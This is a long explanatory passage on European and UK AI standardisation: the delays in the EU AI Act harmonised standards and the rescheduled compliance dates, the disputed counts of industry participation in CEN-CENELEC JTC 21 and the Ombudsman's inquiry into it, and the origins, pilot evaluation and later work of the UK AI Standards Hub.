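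More specific standards can narrow the choices. JTC 21 is preparing a taxonomy of computer vision tasks (prEN 18288) and a standard for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems (prEN 18281). With a taxonomy, the committee can specify a test for one task, such as finding objects in an image, even if that test doesn't suit face recognition. But this approach gives JTC 21 more standards to write when it is already behind on those the Commission requested.

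### Attempts to speed up

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to deliver the AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The measures allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second vote.

EN 18286 had a second vote anyway, most likely because the committee made technical changes after the enquiry that countries would want to approve. The shortcut therefore saves the least time on drafts that attract the most serious comments, which could easily include a standard on risk management or robustness.

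CEN has since decided to apply the idea to its standards generally. Under CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process*, a standard will normally go directly from a positive enquiry to publication, with a second vote only if the committee agrees on technical changes. An enquiry can also begin with the English text while translators work on the other versions. The first changes were due in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission has proposed wider reforms to make European standardisation faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

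### The postponement and the new dates

The rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. As that date approached, companies faced legal duties with no cited standard to follow. The Commission proposed that the duties start only once standards and other support tools were available, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes.

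The proposal would have spared companies from guessing what the law meant in practice. But it would also have given them an incentive to prolong the drafting, because companies that have to obey the rules also send experts to the committees and could have gained time through delay. Even without a plan to delay, raising one more objection would have been enough.

The EU settled on fixed dates instead. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Its opening paragraphs attribute a "heavier than expected" compliance burden to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

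| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Critics of the delay can fairly point out that the Act never required harmonised standards to exist first. Its requirements are in the law, and a company could have started to meet them in 2024. People who apply for jobs through a badly designed tool will wait sixteen months longer for protection. But a regulator that enforced "appropriate" robustness without an agreed test would probably have spent much of that time arguing with companies over what the word meant. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to develop its own answer, but a small one would find that much harder.

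By October 2026, only the quality management standard had reached the end of the process. European Parliament Research described the rest as still under development:

| Area the Commission requested | What the AI Act asks for | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A continuous process to find and reduce risks | In development |
| Data (Article 10) | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | In development |
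| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Automatic logs of events | In development |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Information that lets users understand and use the output | In development |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People able to monitor the system and intervene | In development |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An appropriate level, stated in the instructions | In development |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies | In development |
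| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resistance to attacks, including tampering with training data | In development |
| Quality management (Article 17) | A documented system for complying with the Act | EN 18286 published and cited |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | A check that the system meets the requirements | In development |

The two supporting standards on computer vision had reached public enquiry. Serbia's standards body, ISS, listed prEN 18281 with a date of 19 March 2026, and Cyprus's, CYS, listed prEN 18288 with a date of 6 July. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and referred their developers to a code of practice instead.

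Even with the new dates, companies may have little time between a standard's citation and the first high-risk duties. EN 18286 took almost fifty weeks to go from the start of public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft entering enquiry in early December 2026 would be cited in the second half of November 2027, about two weeks before those duties apply. Skipping the second vote could save a few months, but a company that has to redesign its logging or retest a model may need longer than that.

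If a standard is still missing in December 2027, the corresponding duty will apply anyway. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill such gaps. This would help companies understand what it expects, but following guidance does not give them a presumption of conformity.

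## Who takes part in standards committees, and who can see their work

About 200 people registered for the November 2025 meeting of JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the standards for the EU AI Act. They came from 22 European countries, with observers from Japan and Canada, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The standards they write will affect people who apply for jobs, loans or benefits through high-risk AI systems. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members or their employers.

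### What it takes to join

Standards bodies do not pay the experts who write their standards. An employer usually covers an expert's salary and travel, and experts without that support work unpaid. The November meeting lasted four days and was the committee's thirteenth plenary in less than four and a half years, or about three a year. The working groups, which write the texts, also meet between plenaries.

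Keeping up with the drafts takes a lot of time. In early December 2025, at least eleven AI drafts from JTC 21 and SC 42 were open for comments or votes. The experts writing the risk management standard were also working through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in their draft. A company that sells AI can make following this work someone's main task, while a charity with one policy officer for all of digital law has to pick a draft or two and ignore the rest.

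A person can comment usefully on a robustness standard only if they know how engineers test models, what the AI Act requires and how committees word requirements. Few people know all three, even in industry. At the November meeting, Commission officials blamed the committee's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. AFNOR, the French national standards body, is preparing EU-funded training for current and future members.

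People usually join a standards committee through a national standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, explained that a newcomer pays the national body's membership fee and then asks to join its delegation. A company can do this in every country where it has a branch. Her account appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

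Committee members can read the drafts they work on, but outsiders usually have to buy the finished standard. An AI standard can cost well over €100, and it often relies on definitions in another. A job applicant who wants to know what a standard requires of a recruitment tool may therefore need to buy two documents.

The public enquiry is the easiest way to take part, because anyone in a CEN or CENELEC member country can comment on a draft without joining a standards body. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, warns that some national consultations close before the official European deadline. By then, the experts have already settled the draft's structure and most of its wording, and outsiders who comment will not be present when the experts discuss their comments.

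Small companies face many of the same obstacles. In *Making digital regulation work*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) complain of unequal participation and influence in the committees, and warn that standards could keep start-ups out of the market. They have their own interests, since Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association. But their complaint shows that campaign groups are not alone in worrying about the largest companies' influence.

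### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards work and searched online, mostly on LinkedIn, for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It found 143:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
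| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had only one current employee on the committee, while Microsoft and IBM had four each and Amazon had two. All four people from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

A LinkedIn search is more likely to find people who advertise what they do. Consultants have much more reason than civil servants to mention a committee seat, because they sell their expertise. Some of the people the search found may also have left the committee or exaggerated their part in it. The European Commission said in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the membership list had more than 200 experts, so the search found at most about 70% of them.

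The 55% figure is therefore rough. In January 2025 the Commission said it had no official figures, but acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

The European Commission gave quite a different account in February 2026. A group within JTC 21 that works on inclusiveness had sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. The Commission said the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It gave no numbers or response rate, and the results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform that the public cannot open. It also said that the membership list on that platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

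### How both counts could be right

The same people may fall into different groups in the two counts. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with corporations, but a self-employed consultant who filled in the questionnaire could reasonably have ticked "independent". If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were moved out of the industry group, industry's share would fall from 55% to 38%.

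"Civil society" is an equally loose category. ETUC's account of the November meeting lists Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, among the civil society groups, though someone else might well have counted it as industry.

The response rate could matter even more. People who care about inclusiveness are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose a committee has 110 experts who work for companies or consultancies and 90 who do not. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second answer, there will be 44 replies from industry and 54 from everyone else. Industry would appear to make up 45% of the committee when it really makes up 55%.

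The membership may also have changed between the two counts, because the Commission had been urging national authorities to take part.

Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence, because one full-time expert who supplies the first draft can easily have more influence than five who read it in the evenings. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

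Companies with several delegates can also make support look wider than it is. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. That is one person's recollection, but Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment by a company colleague in another country's delegation. A chair judging consensus sees each speaker's name and country, and cannot tell from these that speakers share an employer. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

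National bodies cast the votes, which limits how much influence a company gains by sending more experts to a working group. But the company may also have people on the mirror committees of several countries, where they can influence more than one national vote.

The outcome on quality management suggests that the largest companies do not always get their way. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that global companies wanted European standards to stay as close as possible to international ones. The committee nevertheless wrote EN 18286 for the AI Act, because the Commission had ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was inadequate for that purpose. This is evidence of the Commission's power more than of balance within the committee. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the law's requirements, so the committee's membership matters most for that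 content.

### Four organisations with EU funding and no vote

Under EU law, four organisations represent interests that might otherwise be missing from European standards work. The four, all of which follow JTC 21, are often called the "Annex III organisations", after the part of the 2012 standardisation regulation that sets the criteria for them.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants per year, for all standards work | Part in JTC 21 |
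|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness group; active in several working groups |
| SBS | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |

The grants total about €4.2 million a year and have to cover fields as different as toys, lifts and AI. The Commission gives no separate figure for AI. In its 2025 evaluation of the regulation, it concluded that EU funding mostly offsets the organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the time and cost of the work and a shortage of people with the right skills.

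SBS's post is more important than its title suggests. SBS leads the working group that produced EN 18286 and is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The leader of a working group decides how to run its meetings and when a text is ready to move on, but is expected to stay neutral.

The four organisations can send experts, comment and try to persuade, but only national bodies can vote on a European Standard. To change a country's vote, ETUC needs a trade union on that country's mirror committee. The Commission's evaluation found that the four organisations saw patchy national participation as a weakness. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, sent people to the November meeting as part of national delegations, which makes it less visible as an organisation but brings it closer to the vote.

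Several groups outside the official four also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of national equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit. The Commission says that societal organisations have sent clearly more experts to JTC 21 than to committees for other safety laws. That is probably true, but the comparison is weak, since an equality body has little reason to help write standards for lifts or pressure vessels.

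The four organisations find it harder to contribute to international standards, according to the same evaluation. This affects Europe too, because JTC 21 takes some of its texts from SC 42. For example, ISO and IEC lead the draft on how AI systems should log events. Consumer and worker representatives who take part in European standards work may therefore find that experts have already made the main choices at the international level.

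### Countries without a seat

SC 42 had 48 participating members in 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), while the ITU had 194 member states. So at least three-quarters of the world's countries had no vote on whether to start a new international AI standard. ISO counted 31 participating members in 2020, so either participation has grown or the ITU included observers.

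Small standards bodies find it hard to meet the voting duties of a participating member, because they need people who can judge dozens of documents on subjects from data quality to computer vision. Under ISO's "twinning" arrangement, an experienced national body works alongside one from a developing country. This helps with procedure, but the developing country still needs AI specialists whose employers can spare them.

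Countries that don't help write international standards may still have to use them, because world trade rules favour them. For instance, a test method could require checks in a few major languages and leave out Kiswahili. The joint tests by AI safety institutes found that safeguards varied by language, so a Kenyan regulator would have good reason to want Kiswahili included. If Kenya had no expert in the working group, the regulator would have to raise the point late, as one comment among hundreds.

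### Two judgments about law and access

The secrecy of committee work became a legal question because EU courts have gradually come to treat harmonised standards as part of the law. In the first of the two main cases, James Elliott Construction sued its supplier over crushed rock that swelled and damaged the floors of a building in Dublin. The contract referred to a European standard for such rock, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret that standard.

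The Court said in October 2016 that it could. Although a private body had written the standard, it formed part of EU law because it gained legal effects once the Official Journal published its reference. The Court also relied on the Commission's control of the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

The second case was about who may read a standard. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

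This is awkward for standards bodies, because they fund part of their work by selling standards. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law, but it says a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to ask the Commission for EN 18286 since 14 October 2026. The ruling does not cover the remaining AI Act standards until the Commission cites them, and it does not cover the minutes and comments that would explain why EN 18286 turned out as it did.

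### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of experts who write harmonised standards and to make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests.

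The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. She thought this was hard to reconcile with the court's demand for detailed monitoring. She also asked how many members came from each kind of organisation, and the Commission mentioned the questionnaire in response.

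In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the work and check the results. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. But it refused to treat drafts, agendas and minutes like finished standards. It argued that these documents had no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The standards bodies' code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

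CEN and CENELEC pointed out that they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and the ETUC newsletter had about 500 subscribers. These help readers follow the timetable, but they do not show which organisation argued for a clause.

Anjinho noted on 30 April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court of Justice had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had treated this omission as support for secrecy. Anjinho's reading seems better, because the two groups had never asked the Court for such documents.

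The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

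Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost its main claim but gained official support for more openness. An Ombudsman's decision is not legally binding, so the Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, but it could. CEN and CENELEC already have to report every six months on how they have involved different groups, and a future request for standards could require them to publish the figures.

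Disclosure rules would be stronger if they were written into law, because the standards bodies could not decline them. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The European Parliament and member states could add such rules by amending the proposal.

### Who should settle political questions?

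The complaint is based on a broader argument that standards for the AI Act involve choices that technical experts have no special right to make. Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with health and safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination.

Suppose a recruitment tool selects 80 people to interview from 100 men and 100 women. By the employer's criteria, 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. If the tool selects exactly those applicants, it makes no errors, but 50% of the men and 30% of the women get interviews. To interview 40% of each group, it would have to turn down ten qualified men and invite ten women who do not meet the criteria. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the criteria put women at a disadvantage.

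A standard on bias that limited unequal selection rates would favour a different idea of fairness from one that counted only errors, though an engineer can measure either outcome precisely. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act in effect delegates political decisions like this to the standards bodies, although the EU's system was designed to leave them only technical ones. Anjinho made a similar point in her opening letter when she wrote of "broader discretionary choices" about how people should design and use high-risk AI.

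The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* points out that most firms cannot realistically pass up the presumption of conformity. A committee's choice about fairness could therefore become normal practice for employers across Europe without any parliament voting on it.

The Commission's defence of industry's role is strong. The people who build AI systems know how they fail and which tests are feasible. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and a standard written without them might be impossible to comply with. A committee of ethicists and consumer advocates would have trouble working out what an AI system should log, or how long a log stays useful to an investigator.

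The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which advise it on policy. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Anyone who works for an AI provider has a stake in the AI Act's standards, so the rule would exclude many of the people with the most relevant knowledge.

That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but not a reason to avoid disclosure. A committee can let four Microsoft employees take part and still publish that number. The Commission's January 2025 objections, which concerned personal data and copyright, are also weaker for a list of organisations than for names and drafts. CEN and CENELEC could publish how many experts each organisation has in each national delegation, without naming the experts or giving away a text they hope to sell. Consultants could declare their clients in the same list. Anyone could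 then quickly check the two rival counts of JTC 21.

Publishing full minutes is harder to justify. An engineer may admit in confidence that their employer's product would fail a proposed test, but might say nothing if a competitor or journalist could read the minutes. Delegates can also change their minds more easily in private. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the main disagreements on each draft and how the committee resolved them, without saying who made which remarks.

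The existing safeguards are the Commission's assessment and the formal objection, and both apply mostly at the end of the standard-setting process. They can stop a standard that falls short of the law, but they are less suited to choosing between two lawful versions of fairness. This is because an objector has to show that the standard fails to meet the Act's requirements, and both versions might meet them.

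More civil society seats would help, but a consumer group has no more of a mandate to define fairness than a software company does. The Ada Lovelace Institute has suggested a benchmarking institute that could take up questions JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. Lawmakers could also make the most contested choices themselves, for instance by stating which measure of discrimination applies to recruitment tools and leaving the committee to specify the test. They have mostly avoided such detail because they would have to debate each use of AI at length and revisit their answers as the technology changed.

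## What the UK AI Standards Hub does

The UK AI Standards Hub is a programme that shows people which AI standards exist, teaches them how standards committees work and introduces them to others in the field, in the hope that more people will take part in the committees. Its intended users include the small firms and civil society groups that are often missing from them. The Hub issues no standards and has no vote on those of other organisations. BSI, one of its partners, does publish standards, but it does so as the national standards body, independently of the Hub.

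### Origins and partners

The Hub came out of the National AI Strategy of September 2021, according to NPL's *Establishment of new AI Standards Hub pilot*. Ministers announced the pilot on 12 January 2022 in the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. Chris Philp, then the technology minister, said he wanted the UK to "lead the world in developing AI standards". The announcement also linked the project to investment and jobs after Brexit.

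The Alan Turing Institute, BSI and NPL then held six roundtables with companies and other groups to decide what the AI Standards Hub should offer. The Hub opened on 12 October 2022, according to the Bayes Centre's *Partner News*. Its six-month pilot ran from October 2022 to March 2023. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* (2022) describes a government trial in January 2022, but the pilot was only announced that month.

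| Organisation | What it is | Its part in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | National institute for data science and AI | Led the partnership and did research on AI and its effects on society |
| BSI | National standards body | Supplied knowledge of the committees and a way into them |
| NPL | National measurement institute | Supplied expertise in measurement, including how far to trust an AI test result |
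| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Government department, which took the project over from the culture department | Gave about £1.3 million, set the strategic direction and promoted the Hub to other governments |

The three partners also contributed staff time and other in-kind support. DSIT valued the Hub's independence from government, which it thought made the Hub more credible at home and abroad.

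### Four lines of work

The AI Standards Hub divides its activities into an observatory, a community, training and research. Most of the available figures on their use come from *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), a study of the pilot by the consultancy Oxford Information Labs.

The observatory is a group of searchable libraries on the Hub's website. The main one is a database of AI standards that national and international bodies have published or are still writing. Users can filter the list, see what stage a standard has reached and get a notice when its status changes. Without it, they would have to search each standards body's catalogue separately. The database is a catalogue, so anyone who wants to read a finished standard usually still has to buy it. The other libraries hold government strategies, laws and research papers.

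By the end of the pilot, the database listed 346 standards, and people had searched it more than 6,000 times. The Hub had also pointed users to four drafts that were open for comment. Visitors clicked through to BSI's site for draft standards 793 times, but Taylor and colleagues do not say how many commented.

The community work consists of workshops, webinars and online forums. During the pilot, the Hub held 13 events with 801 live attendees. One workshop collected views for an ISO/IEC standard on explaining AI decisions. Another brought certification bodies together to discuss ISO/IEC 42001 months before its publication, which let them see what they would later have to audit.

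A separate forum for regulators grew from 21 members to 71, drawn from 25 regulatory bodies. Regulators had told the Hub that they lacked the time to influence standards and did not understand them well enough. These problems matter more in the UK than in the EU because the UK relies on its existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. A regulator that wants companies to test their systems properly can refer them to a standard without waiting for Parliament to legislate.

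The Hub's training covers how committees write standards, how to take part and how to use the finished standards. The Hub had seven online modules by the end of the pilot and also ran live sessions. One person from a civil society group told interviewers that standards bodies gave newcomers no introduction to their "very boring documents". Private companies accounted for 35.8% of the Hub's users, and survey respondents from these companies were more interested in the training than in anything else the Hub offered.

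Research was the smallest line of work in the pilot, with two reports and 16 blog posts. Its purpose is to find gaps in the standards and suggest what committees should work on next. When asked what the Hub should study, survey respondents put the relationship between standards, regulation and other forms of governance first.

### A small firm looks for a standard

Suppose an eight-person firm in Leeds sells software that ranks job applicants. Most of its customers are British, but a German retailer has asked which AI standards it follows. The founder, who has never read a standard, opens the Hub's database.

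A search for "recruitment" may find little, because most AI standards apply to every industry. She will probably do better searching for the problems her firm has to solve, such as bias, human oversight or quality management. She then has to work out which results to act on.

| Document | Stage in December 2026 | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | Published in 2023 | Consider a certificate if several customers ask for one |
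| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Published in 2025, guidance only | Use it to plan an assessment of the tool's effects on applicants |
| EN 18286, quality management for the EU AI Act | Published and cited in the Official Journal | Start work on it, since EU duties for hiring tools apply from December 2027 |
| European standard on human oversight | In development | Follow the draft and comment, but avoid costly redesigns until the text settles |

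A standard's development stage shows how likely its text is to change, but not whether it works well. A newly published standard may have had very few users, and a small firm could waste months on one better suited to large companies. Survey respondents wanted the Hub to organise trials of individual standards and let users compare their experiences, which would help with this problem.

Suppose the draft on human oversight reaches public enquiry, and one clause requires a trained person to review every recommendation before the employer acts on it. One of the firm's customers gets 600 applications for a single job. At two minutes each, the review would take twenty hours, and a tired reviewer might approve whatever the software suggests. The founder would prefer a close review of everyone near the cut-off, plus a random sample of the rest.

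She follows the link to BSI's site and submits a comment. A useful comment identifies the clause, explains the problem and proposes replacement wording, because a committee can do little with a complaint that the draft is "too burdensome". If she wants to argue for the change in person, she can apply to join ART/1, BSI's AI committee. Members normally represent an organisation, so she may need a trade association to nominate her.

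ART/1 might reject the proposal. A member who speaks for job applicants could object that someone far below the cut-off deserves a human review too, since a biased tool might have put them there. If the committee agrees with the founder, BSI sends the comment to JTC 21 as part of the UK's response, and the experts there deal with it alongside other countries' comments.

The Hub can help her only with the early steps, by showing her the draft, explaining the procedure and introducing her to people who already sit on ART/1. During the pilot, BSI used the Hub's events to encourage newcomers to comment through that committee. For the later steps, she needs a good argument and enough spare time to keep making it.

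### What the pilot evaluation found

DSIT commissioned the evaluation, which Oxford Information Labs completed in July 2023. The evaluators used a survey of users, 16 interviews, a questionnaire for the partners and DSIT, and the partners' monitoring reports. DSIT, which had funded the Hub, ran the survey and the interviews itself.

The most quoted result is that nearly 70% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards. That figure represents 17 of the 25 people who answered the question (68%). Only 29 people took the survey, although the Hub had 869 user accounts. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 48% to 83%. The sample was not random, and Taylor and colleagues warn that people who had lost interest in the Hub were less likely to reply.

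| Question | Positive answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Hub's information and resources meet your expectations? | 61% | 17 of 28 |
| Is it helping the UK AI community to influence and engage with standards? | 68% | 17 of 25 |
| Is it giving the UK an internationally recognised voice in standards? | 67% | 16 of 24 |
| Is it a good place to collaborate and share knowledge? | 82.4% | Probably 14 of 17 |

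The last count is inferred from the percentage, since no other number of replies up to 29 gives 82.4%. On questions with a ten-point scale, the evaluators counted any score of six or more as positive and called these respondents "promoters". Customer surveys that use this term ordinarily require a nine or ten, so some of the Hub's promoters may have been only mildly pleased.

The evaluation also gives 56% for a question it words identically to the one about the UK's international voice. The survey had two similar questions, about the UK's influence on market behaviour and on policy decisions, so the 56% probably belongs to one of those. The executive summary gives only the 67% figure.

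The interviews are better evidence than the survey because people could explain what they had found useful and give reasons for their criticisms. They described the Hub as a "signposting tool" and especially liked the database. Those who worked in a particular industry wanted material written for it, and several people wanted practical advice on how to apply a standard once they had found it.

The partners struggled to involve civil society, and interest was concentrated around London. Legal agreements with outside organisations took a long time because the Hub's structure was complicated. Two partners sometimes had to send DSIT estimates of their spending instead of actual figures, and DSIT wanted them to address the risk of underspending. The partners also found it hard to plan ahead because they had funding for only six months.

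Taylor and colleagues called the pilot "extremely successful" and made five recommendations. The most urgent was to plan funding for the next two or three years that relies less on government. They also advised the partners to expand the community, prioritise among users' many requests, set measurable targets and explain the Hub's international role more clearly. DSIT could either plan its exit or become a formal partner.

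The evaluation could not show that the Hub had changed the content of any standard, because six months was far too short. Most interviewees also said they could not judge whether the Hub had affected the adoption of standards. Without a comparison group, the evaluation could not show whether a firm that joined a committee after signing up to the Hub would have joined anyway.

### Why BSI still votes in Europe

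BSI stayed in CEN and CENELEC after the UK left the EU, because both are private associations of national bodies, not EU institutions. Seven of CEN's 34 members are from outside the EU, including the standards bodies of Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. When the UK government announced the Hub in January 2022, two years after Brexit, it still described BSI as the UK's representative in the European standards organisations and in ISO and IEC.

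BSI therefore still votes on JTC 21's standards, although the members in the European Economic Area have the final say on those for the AI Act. BSI also has to publish the standards that pass, even if it voted against them. This is how EN 18286, written to support an EU law, became BS EN 18286. "BS" marks the British edition, which has the same requirements as the German or French one.

This is convenient for the firm in Leeds, which can buy the standard from BSI, follow it and use the same work to satisfy both the German retailer and any British customer who asks. But if British regulators wanted a quite different approach to quality management for AI, BSI could not publish it as a rival British Standard unless it left CEN. British exporters would then have to follow two sets of standards, and the UK would lose its say over the European ones.

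### The Hub since the pilot

The Hub has since become much more international. In February 2025 it took part in the Paris AI summit's official side events, at the OECD's headquarters. According to the Hub, speakers from the ITU, the digital rights group Access Now and the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 discussed how more groups could join AI standards work.

A month later the Hub held its first Global Summit in London, with the OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include companies and charities. Speakers came from the European Commission, NIST, a Chinese government research academy and the Kenyan standards body. The second day was about advanced models. The Hub wanted AI safety researchers and standards experts to work together more closely, and invited the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes.

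The second Global Summit took place in Glasgow on 16 and 17 March 2026. Holding it there also answered the complaint that the Hub was too centred on London. The summit dealt more with practice, including how to measure AI systems and check claims about them. One panel discussed the Seoul Statement, which standards bodies had adopted in December 2025 at their own summit, separate from the governments' Seoul summit of May 2024. People attended in person by invitation, and anyone else could watch online.

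In *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, White reports remarks made in Glasgow by David Bell, BSI's standards policy director, and Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD. Bell said that AI was "testing the system like nothing else ever has" and that standards bodies had to change how they work. Aranda said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good".

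UKAS, the national accreditation body, now works closely with the Hub. A UKAS representative joined the partners' welcome in Glasgow. The Hub's website lists UKAS among the organisations behind the project, although the same page still describes the Hub as a partnership of three.

The Turing Institute's position has become less secure. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) describes a "torrid period" in which some critics called for the institute to close. A midterm review published in November 2026 found that it was making "positive progress" on value for money. A job advertisement posted in October, listed in The Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*, does not include standards among the institute's main research areas, which it gives as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI.

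Key people have also changed jobs. Florian Ostmann, who led the Hub's work at the Turing Institute, is now at the London School of Economics. Ana Alania, who chaired the Hub's Paris session for the institute, now manages AI programmes at NPL. A small programme depends heavily on the few people who know how it works, though people who change jobs can keep their contacts, and Turing staff were still helping to develop the Hub in March 2026.

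The Hub's funding is less clear than it was during the pilot. DSIT wanted the partners to take full ownership and find several sources of money, while the partners wanted DSIT to keep contributing. techUK still described the Hub as funded by the UK government in its account of the December 2025 standards summit, but gave no amount.

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT. Responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, while other functions went to the business and culture departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) does not mention AI standards or the Hub, whose website still names DSIT as its government supporter. Any request for more money may now have to go first to a minister who had no part in creating the Hub.

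### Standards in UK assurance policy

The government now supports AI standards mainly to help the market for assurance, which means checking an AI system and giving others evidence that it works as claimed. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK market and estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggested this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. The forecast of almost nineteenfold growth in eleven years deserves some caution, particularly because the government wants to promote the industry.

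Assurance firms need agreed test methods for the same reason the safety institutes do. Two firms using different methods could reach opposite verdicts on the Leeds company's hiring tool. An agreed method would also let UKAS judge whether each firm had carried out the test competently.

The roadmap includes accreditation by UKAS as one way to raise the quality of assurance firms. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the main drawback is that there are still few technical standards, covering a limited range of subjects. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. That is a sensible start, but a buyer may care more about how a particular product performs.

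In the roadmap, the UK government promised a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, a framework of the skills that profession would need, and an innovation fund for new assurance methods. It launched the consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists BSI, NPL and UKAS among the founding members. The members will also write a voluntary code of ethics and identify the information that assurance firms need from the companies they check, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

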